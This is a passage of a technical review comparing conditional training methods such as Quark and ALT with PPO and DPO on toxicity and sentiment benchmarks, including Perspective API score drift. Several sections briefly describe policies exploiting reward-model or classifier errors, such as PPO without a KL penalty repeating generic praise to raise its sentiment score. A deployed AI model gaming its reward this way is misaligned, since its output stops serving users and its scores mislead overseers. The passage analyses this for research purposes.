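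To remedy this, Paster and colleagues propose conditioning on an average that luck can't affect. Their method groups recorded games by behaviour and labels each game with the average return of its group. In Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, this raised the best score from 0.80 to 0.99 out of 1. A reward model does something similar for text, since it learns from many ratings and gives the same text the same score every time. Conditioning on reward-model scores is therefore safer than conditioning on individual ratings. The reward model can still be wrong, but its errors are consistent and affect every method that uses it.

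Brandfonbrener and colleagues state three conditions under which a conditioned policy earns roughly the reward it is asked for:

- **Near-determinism.** The same action in the same state almost always has the same result. Let ε be the chance that it doesn't.
- **Consistency.** The requested reward falls by whatever the policy has already earned.
- **Coverage.** At least a share α of the data earned the requested reward.

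The shortfall is then at most ε × (1/α + 2) × H², where H is the number of steps. For a single response with a fixed reward function, the first condition, near-determinism, holds exactly because the chosen tokens fully determine the score, so ε is 0 and there is no shortfall. Consistency also holds, since there is no reward before the end. Only coverage can fail. In a conversation of several turns, near-determinism fails too, since the same answer can lead to different replies from the user. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the real tasks where chance affects the outcome.

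### When high scores are rare

If no response in the data earned a label, P(c | x) is zero and the conditional distribution is undefined under Bayes' rule, so the model has to extrapolate. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance followed the requested return up to about the highest in the dataset and then fell sharply. How sharply it fell depended on the data and the type of network. Hu and colleagues got better results when they requested a reward of 5.0, so a language model may extrapolate better from written numbers, but the loss does not ensure this.

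Rare labels are also a problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on the error from limited data is proportional to 1/α, where α measures how common the label is, and shrinks only with the fourth root of the dataset's size. If a label becomes half as common, keeping the same guarantee takes 16 times as much data. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real models may need much less data.

High-scoring responses become rarer as length increases. Suppose a perfect score requires ten good sentences in a row. If the reference model writes a good sentence half the time, one response in 1,024 is perfect, and if it does so a tenth of the time, one in 10 billion is. The dataset might contain plenty of good sentences, but a label on the whole response doesn't show which ones they are. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a small decision problem with this property, where the amount of data conditioning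 needs grows exponentially with the number of steps. Methods that evaluate individual steps avoid this because they can combine good parts of different attempts.

Another test of the idea used a simulated object moving on a plane towards a goal. Conditional methods did well when the reward rose gradually as the object neared the goal. When a ring of negative reward surrounded the goal, almost no random walk in the data earned a positive total reward, and the conditional methods never learned to earn one.

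Labelling individual sentences makes high scores less rare in text data, and so does repeated sampling, which Quark uses. PPO doesn't depend on a dataset's coverage, but it can't reinforce a response that the policy never samples, so very rare successes also slow its training.

### Is conditioning better in principle?

One argument for conditional training is that it keeps a language model a predictor of text. RLHF pushes the model towards whatever scores highest and removes any variation that lowers reward, whereas conditional training teaches the model to reproduce the full range of highly rated text. This is useful when someone wants several different suggestions to choose from. Conditional training may also be safer when raters make mistakes, because the highest-scoring text may exploit their errors, and a developer can instead request a score that ordinary good responses often get. However,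 conditional training is a harder learning problem, since the model has to learn the whole distribution of good text.

In the example, safety depends more on how strongly each method is pushed toward high reward than on the choice of method. If the reward model mistakenly gives a score of 2 to a piece of gibberish that the reference model produces once in 10,000 times, the KL-penalised optimum at β = 0.1 produces it about 95% of the time. Conditioning on a reward of at least 0.5 produces it about once in 7,000 times, because dividing by 0.7 can't make any text more than 1.43 times as likely as before. But at β = 0.5, the KL-penalised policy produces the gibberish only 0.2% of the time, while a conditional model asked for a score of 2 produces nothing else.

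Korbak, Perez and Buckley give the main reply to the claim about diversity. In Bayesian terms, the reference model is a prior, exp(r/β) is evidence about which texts are good, and the KL-penalised optimum is the posterior. RLHF with a KL penalty is therefore also a kind of conditioning, and only reinforcement learning without the penalty collapses. They add that generative distributional control, another method, gets comparable results by minimising a divergence from a target distribution, though it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution, rather than because it maximises reward. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), accordingly treats RLHF and conditional training as two ways of conditioning a model on human preferences.

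The algebra supports this reply. In the example, the KL-penalised policy at β = 0.5 is more varied than the conditional one. Both targets preserve the reference model's relative odds for texts with equal rewards. If a true answer and a false one get the same score, and the reference model produces the true one three times as often, it remains three times as likely under either target. Only conditioning also preserves the odds between acceptable texts with different scores.

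The reply concerns the optimum, so it is weaker as a description of trained models. With β at 0.001, the lowest published value mentioned earlier, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e^1000, and the posterior nearly collapses. Such models probably stay varied because training stops long before that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence. The penalty allows more reward at the same KL divergence, as the formula predicts, but the extra reward reflects no real improvement in quality. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that the Bayesian view does not yet explain how reward grows with KL divergence during training, and that it helps little in choosing settings.

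People disagree about whether diversity is worth preserving. In the discussion of the forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, one commenter objects that the best action is not random, so a model should settle on the output that looks best. Another replies that feedback may never be good enough for that, in which case staying close to existing text is an important protection against optimising for bad feedback. The paper argues that a full distribution is useful even for tasks such as summarisation, where a user needs only one good output, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most probable output is often poor.

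## Results on toxicity

Most of the evidence comparing PPO with conditional training on toxicity comes from one experiment, which Lu and colleagues ran on GPT-2 in 2022. Quark, their conditional training method, produced text that was more fluent and slightly less toxic than PPO's. However, later updates to the classifier that scored both methods have changed toxicity scores by more than the difference between them.

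### How the test works

RealToxicityPrompts contains about 100,000 prompts, each the opening of a sentence from an English web page. Its creators used the Perspective API to select 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. Lu and colleagues trained their models on 85,000 of the prompts and tested them on 10,000 others that Perspective had rated non-toxic.

The model writes 25 continuations of each test prompt, and Perspective scores each one from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The training reward is the same score reversed, so harmless text gets a reward of 1. The two metrics are average maximum toxicity, as in Quark's ablations, and toxic probability, the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

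Both measures depend only on the most toxic continuation for each prompt. If a model wrote 24 polite continuations and one insult scoring 0.9 for every prompt, its average maximum toxicity would be at least 0.9 and its toxic probability would be 1, even though 96% of its continuations were polite.

### PPO and Quark on GPT-2

Lu and colleagues started from GPT-2 large, which has 774 million parameters. They also tested the trained models on WritingPrompts, a set of short-story prompts that neither method used in training.

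| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic probability | Perplexity | Average maximum toxicity, story prompts | Toxic probability, story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untrained | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.3 | 0.572 | 0.610 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.3 | 0.234 | 0.048 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.5 | 0.193 | 0.018 |

Both methods removed most of the toxicity. On RealToxicityPrompts, PPO's reduction in average maximum toxicity was 93% as large as that of Quark, a conditional training method. The original GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 5,200 of the 10,000 prompts, compared with 440 for PPO and 350 for Quark. If all prompts were equally likely to lead to toxic continuations, about 2.9% of GPT-2's continuations would be toxic, compared with 0.18% of PPO's and 0.14% of Quark's.

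Quark's lead was wider on the story prompts, where its toxic probability was less than half of PPO's. Its text also had lower perplexity on both sets of prompts. On RealToxicityPrompts, Quark and PPO scored the same on the paper's measure of distinct word sequences, so Quark didn't lower toxicity by repeating a few safe phrases.

With 10,000 test prompts, luck in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the difference between 440 and 350. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because a second run with a different random seed could give either method a different score. Lu and colleagues report no error bars, citing limited computing resources.

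Quark's developers also implemented the PPO baseline themselves. Their appendix describes a grid search over Quark's number of groups, KL weight and sampling frequency, but lists no settings for PPO. A team usually knows how to tune its own method better than a rival one, and better settings for PPO could plausibly close the gap of 0.022.

Standard Quark had an average maximum toxicity of 0.196, slightly lower than PPO's 0.218. Quark's offline ablation, which sampled only from the original model, scored 0.291, clearly worse than PPO. The conditional loss therefore beat PPO only when it had fresh samples from the updated model, and the source of the text made more difference than the choice between PPO and Quark. The 0.291 comes from the validation prompts and PPO's score from the test prompts, but standard Quark scored almost the same on both.

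### What human raters found

Lu and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare Quark's continuations with those of six other models, including PPO, on 100 randomly chosen prompts. Three raters judged which text in each pair was less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, which followed better from the prompt, and which was more fluent. The table shows how often they favoured each method, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

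| Judgement | RealToxicityPrompts: Quark | RealToxicityPrompts: PPO | Story prompts: Quark | Story prompts: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic | 12% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| More topical | 22% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| More fluent | 28% | 18% | 32% | 20% |

The paper's table shows that Quark and PPO tied on RealToxicityPrompts when raters judged toxicity, but its text says that raters found Quark less toxic than every baseline on both sets of prompts.

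Quark's lead of 15% to 8% on the story prompts is also weak evidence. The 1,200 comparisons covered six rival models and two sets of prompts, or about 100 for each combination. If the percentages correspond to 15 and 8 comparisons, 23 coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about one time in five.

However, the human test was not very sensitive, so the tie doesn't show that the two methods are equally safe. Quark also tied at 12% each with DAPT, a baseline that continues GPT-2's pretraining on non-toxic text, even though DAPT's average maximum toxicity was 0.428, more than twice Quark's. This is probably because raters saw randomly chosen continuations, while the automatic measure uses the worst of 25. When fewer than one continuation in 100 is toxic, 100 random pairs contain hardly any toxic text to compare. Showing raters the continuation with the highest toxicity score for each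 prompt would have tested the automatic result more directly.

The human judgements more strongly support Quark's advantage in fluency, which agrees with its lower perplexity. The raters also found its text more relevant to the prompt, which neither automatic toxicity score measures.

### One classifier as reward and test

This experiment used Perspective to select the prompts, compute the training reward and score the results. If the classifier makes a mistake, training rewards the model for exploiting it, and the test counts the result as an improvement. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and describes this kind of circular evaluation as a problem throughout the field.

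Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic in early tests by Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the service. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it also flags too much African-American English and too many reclaimed slurs, while it misses hateful text that relies on background knowledge. A model can therefore lower its score by no longer insulting people, by no longer mentioning gay people, or by making its insults less explicit, and the score doesn't show which of these happened.

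Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit Perspective's biases. Some of Quark's lead over PPO could therefore come from a better fit to Perspective. Training both methods against the same classifier doesn't obviously favour either, but a method that optimises the reward more effectively can score better through the classifier's errors as well as its correct judgements. Lu and colleagues could easily have checked this by scoring the same continuations with an unrelated classifier.

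The size of a difference in scores is also hard to interpret. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a Perspective score doesn't correspond to how severe a text is, how common such text is or how many people would object to it. A fall from 0.4 to 0.2 therefore doesn't mean the text has become half as offensive.

### How the scores changed over time

Jigsaw retrains Perspective without giving users version numbers or announcing every change. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

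Many of the old toxicity scores were clearly wrong. The score for the opening "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, so a policy trained against the 2020 version would have lost reward for writing about arthropods. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02.

About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, while only 232 of the roughly 77,000 originally rated non-toxic moved to toxic, so a test set drawn from the original non-toxic prompts would probably still be almost entirely non-toxic. The retraining matters much more for the scores of continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of UDDIA, a method that detoxifies text during generation, a few months after the method was published. The average maximum toxicity of the same text fell from 33.2% to 23.6%.

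Toxicity scores did not all fall by the same proportion, so old rankings became unreliable. After rescoring, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the other methods than when its results were published, and DAPT looked less toxic. On HELM, a public benchmark of language models that was only about six months old, rescoring moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore all text before comparing methods, and to treat scores for unpublished text as out of date.

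### ALT's claimed 62% reduction

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* claims that ALT, a variant of Quark with verbal labels, reduces toxicity by 62% compared with PPO. The 62% is the relative drop from PPO's score of 0.218 to ALT's 0.082, but these scores come from different versions of Perspective.

| Model | When Perspective scored it | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic probability |
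|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | January to May 2022 | 0.218 | 0.044 |
| Quark | January to May 2022 | 0.196 | 0.035 |
| Quark, same model | September to November 2023 | 0.148 | 0.018 |
| ALT | September to November 2023 | 0.082 | 0.004 |

The ALT team copied PPO's score from Lu and colleagues but retested the old Quark model. Quark's average maximum toxicity fell from 0.196 to 0.148 without further training. This drop of 0.048 is more than twice the original gap between Quark and PPO, so the 2022 comparison could look different with a later version of the scorer.

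The fairest comparison available is with Quark's 2023 score, and ALT's score is about 45% lower. ALT's advantage over PPO is unknown. The results of Pozzobon and colleagues give no reason to expect that PPO's score would fall by the same proportion as Quark's, but if it did, it would be about 0.165, and ALT's would be 50% lower.

Even the 45% may overstate the benefit of verbal labels. Quark was trained against the 2022 version of Perspective, while the ALT team used the 2023 version for both training and testing. Part of ALT's lead could come from training against the same version that scored it. ALT's loss also included an entropy term, which Quark's did not. The runs were otherwise well matched, with the same base model, the same KL weight, 16 rounds of sampling and about a million training examples each.

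On the story prompts, ALT scored 0.113. The paper lists Quark at 0.193 both before and after rescoring, so the ALT team apparently didn't rescore that test. The apparent 41% improvement probably also compares results from two versions of the scorer.

Still, ALT's toxicity was much lower than Quark's at nearly the same perplexity, and a difference this large is unlikely to come entirely from the change of scorer. The result supports the idea that a conditional method with fresh samples can do better than the original Quark. It remains unclear how a PPO run trained and tested on the 2023 version would compare.

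### Toxicity after conditional pretraining

Korbak and colleagues used conditional training from the start of pretraining and found a larger proportional reduction. Their model with ordinary pretraining had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, while the model trained with good and bad tokens averaged 0.0011, about 13 times lower. The score was still falling when training ended.

Labelling from the start also worked better than switching to the conditional loss halfway through pretraining, and switching after 90% of pretraining was worse still. Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is more effective to avoid learning the unwanted behaviour than to learn it and then unlearn it.

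These scores look much lower than those for GPT-2 large, but they measure something else:

- **Average rather than worst case.** Korbak and colleagues averaged the toxicity of 4,096 samples, instead of taking the worst of 25 continuations for each prompt.
- **No prompts.** The models generated text from nothing, or from the good token alone, so no sentence opening steered them towards an insult.
- **A different scorer.** The scores come from Detoxify, an open classifier, which also supplied the training labels. This experiment therefore has the same circularity as the tests with Perspective.
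- **A different model.** The models had 124 million parameters and learned from scratch, whereas Quark and PPO adjusted a finished model about six times as large.

The team also published no PPO score from the same experiment, because it considered its reinforcement learning runs uncompetitive and left them out. Without details of those runs, readers can't tell whether they failed because of poor settings or a weakness in reinforcement learning. The reduction from 0.0141 to 0.0011 therefore shows how much conditional pretraining improves on ordinary pretraining, but not how it compares with PPO.

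The experiment provides useful evidence about the loss because several methods used the same fixed training text. Reward-weighted regression reduced toxicity only slightly, as did a version that used advantages instead of raw rewards. Filtering reduced it more, but conditional training had the lowest toxicity and stayed closest to GPT-3, which was how the team measured general ability.

Reward-weighted regression can in theory have the same target as KL-penalised reinforcement learning, but on fixed text, putting the score in the input worked much better than using it as a weight. PPO avoids part of the difficulty by generating new text, so this result doesn't show how PPO would have done.

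Unlikelihood training, applied here to toxic segments, was the most resistant both to prompts designed to provoke toxic text and to a set of difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. However, it did very badly at predicting the last word of a passage, so its safety came with a large loss of ability.

Labels in pretraining may also work at a larger scale. Korbak and colleagues report that the developers of PaLM 2, a large Google model from 2023, got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. This result also lacks a comparison with PPO.

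### Replications and larger models

No other team appears to have trained both PPO and Quark and compared their toxicity. Later papers repeat the scores from Lu and colleagues, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), which uses a reward model to steer text during generation, rescored the output of its other baselines in May and June 2023 but copied theirs for PPO and Quark.

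The paper gives a sensible reason for this exception. PPO and Quark were trained against Perspective, so training with a new version of the classifier would have produced different models, and rescoring the old output would not show how well those models would do. Finding out would require retraining with both methods, which takes a lot of compute. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024), which adds a language model's critiques to reinforcement learning, again uses Perspective as both the reward and the test on the 10,000 non-toxic prompts.

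Research on newer and larger models has mostly examined other methods. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) studied DPO on four models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. It used 1,199 especially provocative prompts, generated text by taking the most probable token at each step, and scored the output with Detoxify, so its scores can't be compared with those found by taking the worst of 25 random continuations for each prompt and averaging the results.

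*IF-GUIDE* (2025) compares offline methods on Llama-3.2-1B, again using Detoxify to score toxicity. On AttaQ, a set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers, average maximum toxicity was 0.315 after filtering the training data and 0.391 after DPO. On BOLD, whose prompts come from Wikipedia, DPO had the lower score, 0.117 compared with 0.148 for filtering. The paper suggests that DPO did better on BOLD because its preference pairs also came from Wikipedia.

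A model trained on a fixed dataset can do better on prompts that resemble that data. Models trained with PPO and Quark, which use the model's own samples, kept most of their improvement when Lu and colleagues switched to story prompts. The two experiments differ too much to show that training on fresh samples was the reason.

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) tested methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged. On AttaQ, Llama 3.1-8B had an average maximum toxicity of 0.222 without any intervention. A strong setting of reward-augmented decoding lowered this to 0.146 and cut the share of toxic responses from 10.1% to 3.0%, while perplexity rose slightly, from 3.11 to 3.35. The starting score of 0.222 is not directly comparable with PPO's similar score on GPT-2, because the Llama test used different prompts and took the maximum over only three completions,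 which were much alike because they were generated at a low temperature.

It is therefore unknown whether the gap between PPO and Quark would grow or shrink on a larger model. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which instead rewrites toxic training text and then fine-tunes on the result, found a weaker effect with larger base models. It also averaged its main results over five runs. The comparison between PPO and Quark would be much easier to judge if its results had been averaged in the same way.

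### What the closure of Perspective means

Researchers will soon be unable to repeat these tests exactly. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Researchers who already have access can use Perspective until then, but Jigsaw planned to handle requests for access or larger quotas only until February 2026.

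In a replication, testing one model requires 250,000 toxicity scores, because 25 continuations are scored for each of 10,000 prompts. Training a model with Quark requires about 1.4 million more if each of the 16 sampling rounds covers all 85,000 training prompts. Several runs with different seeds would multiply both figures.

PPO's score of 0.218 comes from a 2022 version of Perspective that is no longer available, and the current version cannot reproduce the 2022 scores exactly. Researchers could still use the current version to compare new PPO, Quark and ALT runs under the same conditions, but nobody has published such a comparison. After Perspective closes, they will need another scorer to make one.

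Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Developers of new classifiers can compare their own scores with this record, but it can't provide scores for text that a newly trained policy writes. Someone could train a model on the record to imitate Perspective, but that model would make its own errors, and a policy trained against it could learn to exploit them.

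Detoxify is the most widely used open substitute for Perspective. Researchers can keep a fixed copy of it, which would prevent the silent changes that affected ALT's comparison. But its developers trained it on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so it inherits much of Perspective's definition of toxicity, and they warn that it rates profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the underlying model, which would cause the same problem as the changes to Perspective.

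For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers checked against human judgements. A new comparison of PPO and Quark could use a fixed open classifier to train both, then human raters and a second classifier, trained on different data, to test them. After Perspective closes, the Quark model that the ALT team rescored can still write continuations for a new classifier to score, as could a saved PPO model.

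## Results on sentiment

Sentiment is a common test for alignment methods because a small classifier can supply the reward. The classifier scores how positive each text is from 0 to 1, and it can process millions of samples without new human labels. It can also replace the labelers who compare responses, by picking the more positive of two continuations to form a preference pair for methods such as DPO. Every method can then train towards the same reward, and researchers can measure exactly how much reward each method gets.

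The sentiment test leaves out most of what makes human preferences hard to learn. Labelers disagree with each other, reward models predict their preferences imperfectly, and a helpful answer has to be true and relevant as well as pleasant. A sentiment classifier would probably score "Great movie!" highly after any prompt. Results on sentiment therefore mainly show how well a method optimises a given reward, and are weaker evidence of whether people would like the output.

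### PPO and Quark on web text

Lu and colleagues also compared PPO with Quark on sentiment, again starting from GPT-2 large. The prompts came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The reward came from a public classifier trained on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with human sentiment labels. Anyone can keep a copy of this classifier, so these results, unlike the Perspective results, could be reproduced with the same scorer.

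The team trained on 85,000 prompts, once to make the text positive and once to make it negative. They tested on 2,500 negative, 2,500 positive and 5,000 neutral prompts, with 25 continuations of each. The score is the share of all continuations that the classifier rated positive, whereas the toxicity measures depend on the single worst continuation.

The table also includes DExperts and CTRL. DExperts steers GPT-2 during generation with one model of the wanted sentiment and another of the unwanted sentiment. CTRL is the early model with control codes. Lu and colleagues took all the scores except those for PPO and Quark from an earlier paper.

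| Model | Trained for positive text: positive share, negative prompts | Same, neutral prompts | Perplexity | Trained for negative text: positive share, positive prompts | Same, neutral prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untrained | 0.0% | 50.0% | 11.4 | 99.1% | 50.0% | 11.4 |
| CTRL | 18.9% | 61.8% | 43.8 | 79.1% | 37.6% | 35.9 |
| DExperts | 36.4% | 94.5% | 25.8 | 36.0% | 3.8% | 45.9 |
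| PPO | 43.1% | 94.1% | 15.2 | 32.2% | 3.7% | 15.5 |
| Quark | 46.6% | 95.0% | 14.5 | 27.5% | 2.8% | 14.7 |

Quark did better than PPO in all four tests. It led by 3.4 points on negative prompts, 4.7 points on positive prompts, and 0.9 points on neutral prompts, whether the target sentiment was positive or negative. On prompts with the opposite sentiment to the target, PPO shifted sentiment about 93% as much as Quark did, the same proportion as on toxicity. Quark's text also had slightly lower perplexity, so its lead didn't come from sacrificing fluency.

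The neutral prompts are too easy to separate the best methods, and DExperts scored about as well as PPO on them. The other prompts are much harder. Almost none of GPT-2's 62,500 continuations of the negative prompts were positive, which suggests that the prompts were chosen for that reason. Even Quark failed on them more than half the time.

CTRL is the only offline conditional model in the comparison, and it performed far worse than both PPO and Quark. This is weak evidence about offline conditional training, because CTRL is a different model with its own training data, and its training did not use this classifier's scores. A version of Quark that sampled only from the original GPT-2 would be a better test, but Lu and colleagues ran that version only on toxicity.

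Human raters also favoured Quark. They found its text more positive than PPO's in 16% of comparisons and less positive in 6%. For negative text, they judged Quark's more negative in 37% and PPO's in 21%. They apparently had no preference in the remaining comparisons. The experiment had 2,400 comparisons across six rival models and two target sentiments, or about 200 for each result. If the percentages correspond to 32 comparisons against 12, and 74 against 42, splits this uneven would each occur by chance less than 1% of the time if raters had no real preference. This is stronger evidence than the human toxicity test provided, probably because any random continuation can show sentiment, while toxic text is rare.

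The raters also judged Quark's text more fluent than PPO's, by 33% to 28% for positive text and 31% to 20% for negative text. The result for positive text may partly reflect a liking for cheerful text. Raters called Quark's positive continuations more fluent than the original GPT-2's by 36% to 10%, although GPT-2 had the lower perplexity. They favored Quark's negative continuations over GPT-2's by only 28% to 24%.

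### Repeated runs on film reviews

As with toxicity, the gaps between Quark and PPO are hard to judge without repeated runs. Another sentiment experiment gives an idea of how much PPO's results vary. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) present RL4LMs, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning. In one of their tests, the smallest GPT-2 reads up to 64 tokens of an IMDb film review and writes 48 more, which should be as positive as possible.

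They compared PPO with supervised training on the positive reviews alone, which is filtering on a fixed dataset. They also tested their own variant of PPO, natural language policy optimisation (NLPO), which stops the policy from sampling tokens to which a recent copy of the policy assigns low probability. The table gives the average classifier score and its standard deviation over five runs.

| Training | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
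|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 ± 0.006 | 32.2 |
| Supervised, positive reviews only | 0.539 ± 0.004 | 35.5 |
| PPO | 0.602 ± 0.012 | 33.8 |
| NLPO | 0.611 ± 0.023 | 33.8 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.626 ± 0.014 | 35.0 |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 0.838 ± 0.061 | 41.9 |

PPO scored 0.063 higher than supervised training. This gap is about five times the standard deviation across PPO's runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance variation in training. The difference between PPO and NLPO was smaller than the standard deviation of either.

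With a tighter limit on KL divergence, PPO's standard deviation rose to 0.022. If Quark's and PPO's scores had similar standard deviations, of 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points, the difference between single runs of two equally good methods would have a standard deviation of 1.7 to 3.1 points. Quark's leads of 3.4 and 4.7 points are larger than that, but not by enough to rule out luck in either case. The neutral prompts are harder to assess, since scores near 0% or 100% probably vary less. These estimates are rough because the two experiments used different prompts, model sizes and scores.

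Quark's lead in both directions is less likely to be luck, since each direction required separate training runs. But poor settings could still have hurt PPO in every run. Quark used the same settings as for toxicity, so its success on sentiment did not depend on special tuning. PPO can be sensitive to a single setting. When Ramamurthy and colleagues changed the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 1, the usual value for language models, PPO's average sentiment score rose from 0.605 to 0.651, but its perplexity also rose, from 33.5 to 41.0.

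The experiment also compared how well each method used human-labelled reviews. Supervised training on 1,000 positive reviews gave a score of 0.531, and using 10,000 raised it only to 0.539. PPO reached 0.598 with a reward classifier trained on 2,000 labelled reviews, both positive and negative. Ramamurthy and colleagues conclude that labels are more useful for training a reward function than for choosing texts to imitate. However, PPO could also train on any number of new samples scored by its classifier, while the supervised model had only the reviews. A conditional model could have learned from the negative reviews as well, but the experiment did not include one.

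Human ratings gave weaker evidence of PPO's advantage. The average sentiment rating was 3.10 for the untrained model, 3.43 for the supervised one and 3.58 for PPO. PPO's improvement on the untrained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the supervised model was not (p = 0.59). NLPO's lead over the supervised model was not significant either, although the paper's overview lists IMDb as a task where reinforcement learning beats supervised training in human judgement. The raters also agreed little with one another about sentiment, scoring between 0.12 and 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The classifier can therefore detect differences between methods that are too small for people to notice reliably.

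### Reward against KL divergence

Removing the KL penalty raised PPO's score on the film reviews from 0.602 to 0.838, a much larger change than any switch of algorithm produced. The policy did this by writing praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about, and human raters found its text less coherent. A sentiment score can therefore depend more on how far a policy has moved from the reference model than on how well its training method works.

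To compare the methods fairly, researchers can train each one several times with different limits on drift, then plot every policy's reward against its KL divergence. The better method earns more reward at the same divergence. For example, a method that scores 0.90 at a divergence of 12 may reach only 0.80 at 4, which makes it worse at that divergence than a method that scores 0.85 there. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how much drift is acceptable.

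Rafailov and colleagues made this comparison for DPO and PPO on IMDb. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 large on film reviews, then had a sentiment classifier pick the more positive of two continuations to create preference pairs. They ran PPO with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats per continuation, and DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Every 100 training steps, they measured each policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. The sweep also covered these baselines:

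- PPO with the classifier's own score as its reward, instead of a reward model learned from the pairs. The team ran both a standard implementation and one with normalised rewards and better-tuned settings.
- Supervised training on the preferred continuations alone.
- Unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of preferred continuations and lowers that of rejected ones.

DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence, even compared with PPO trained on the true reward. Errors in a learned reward model can't explain that gap, and in theory DPO and PPO have the same optimum. PPO's lower reward therefore suggests that it didn't optimise its objective as well as DPO did.

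DPO trained on fixed pairs and PPO on fresh samples, so this result also shows that an offline method can beat an online one. By contrast, in experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Lanchantin and colleagues, fresh samples improved the same kind of preference loss. In the IMDb test, the two methods differed in their loss as well as the source of their text. The test was also unusually easy for an offline method because the classifier labelled every pair consistently, which human labellers do not do.

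The labels were not perfectly suited to DPO, however. DPO's link to the KL-penalised optimum assumes that a response with a slightly higher reward wins only slightly more than half of its comparisons, but here the more positive continuation always won. A pair with scores of 0.51 and 0.50 got the same label as one with 0.99 and 0.01. PPO with the true reward still did worse than DPO, although it could use the size of these differences.

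As with Quark, the team that invented the new method also tuned the PPO baseline. The sweep had 22 runs across all the methods, enough for only about one per setting, so the experiment doesn't show how much the curves would vary with different random seeds. The sweep did cover several strengths of the KL limit for PPO, so a single badly chosen limit is unlikely to explain the result.

The experiment did not include a conditional method. The closest method was supervised training on preferred continuations, which discards the rejected text instead of labelling it. DPO's advantage is therefore not direct evidence about Quark or offline conditional training.

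In principle, conditional training could do very well on this plot. Suppose the reward is 1 for positive text and 0 for negative text, and half of the reference model's continuations are positive. A perfectly trained conditional model would then produce only positive text at a KL divergence of −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats, which is the minimum for any method. If only one continuation in 100 were positive, the minimum would be 4.6 nats. With graded rewards, even a perfectly trained conditional model can fall below the best possible curve, as in the earlier example with the greeting and the complaint. A real model would also learn the distribution imperfectly, so only an experiment can show how close it would come.

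Lu and colleagues report only one policy per method for each direction, so their results do not provide such a curve for Quark. Quark had a better sentiment score and lower perplexity than PPO, which makes it less likely that the two policies are at different points on the same curve. But a policy can keep its perplexity low while moving far from its reference model, for example by repeating the same praise for a film.

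### Implicit language Q-learning

Sentiment also appears in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022), which argues for a different kind of offline reinforcement learning, ILQL. ILQL learns from a fixed dataset with rewards. It trains one language model to imitate the data and another to estimate Q(h, a), the reward to expect after adding token a to the text h, and V(h), the value of the text so far.

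If V were an ordinary average, a promising opening could look bad because most writers continued it badly. ILQL instead trains V to lean towards the best continuations in the data, with the loss

loss = |τ − 1(Q < V)| × (Q − V)²

where 1(Q < V) is 1 if Q is smaller than V and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, this gives the average. A τ closer to 1 makes it more costly to underestimate a good continuation than to overestimate a bad one.

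Snell and colleagues illustrate the benefit with invented film reviews. Good reviews tend to begin "The movie was" and bad ones "The movie wasn't", but the very best also begin "The movie wasn't". Suppose the first opening always earns a reward of 0.7, while the second earns 1 in one case out of ten and 0 otherwise, depending on the next word. The second has an average reward of 0.1, so a method that compares averages chooses the first. With τ at 0.99, ILQL assigns the second a value of about 0.92 and chooses it instead.

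To generate text, ILQL adds β × (Q(h, a) − V(h)) to each token's log-probability under the imitating model, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A larger β means stronger steering, the opposite of its effect in a KL penalty.

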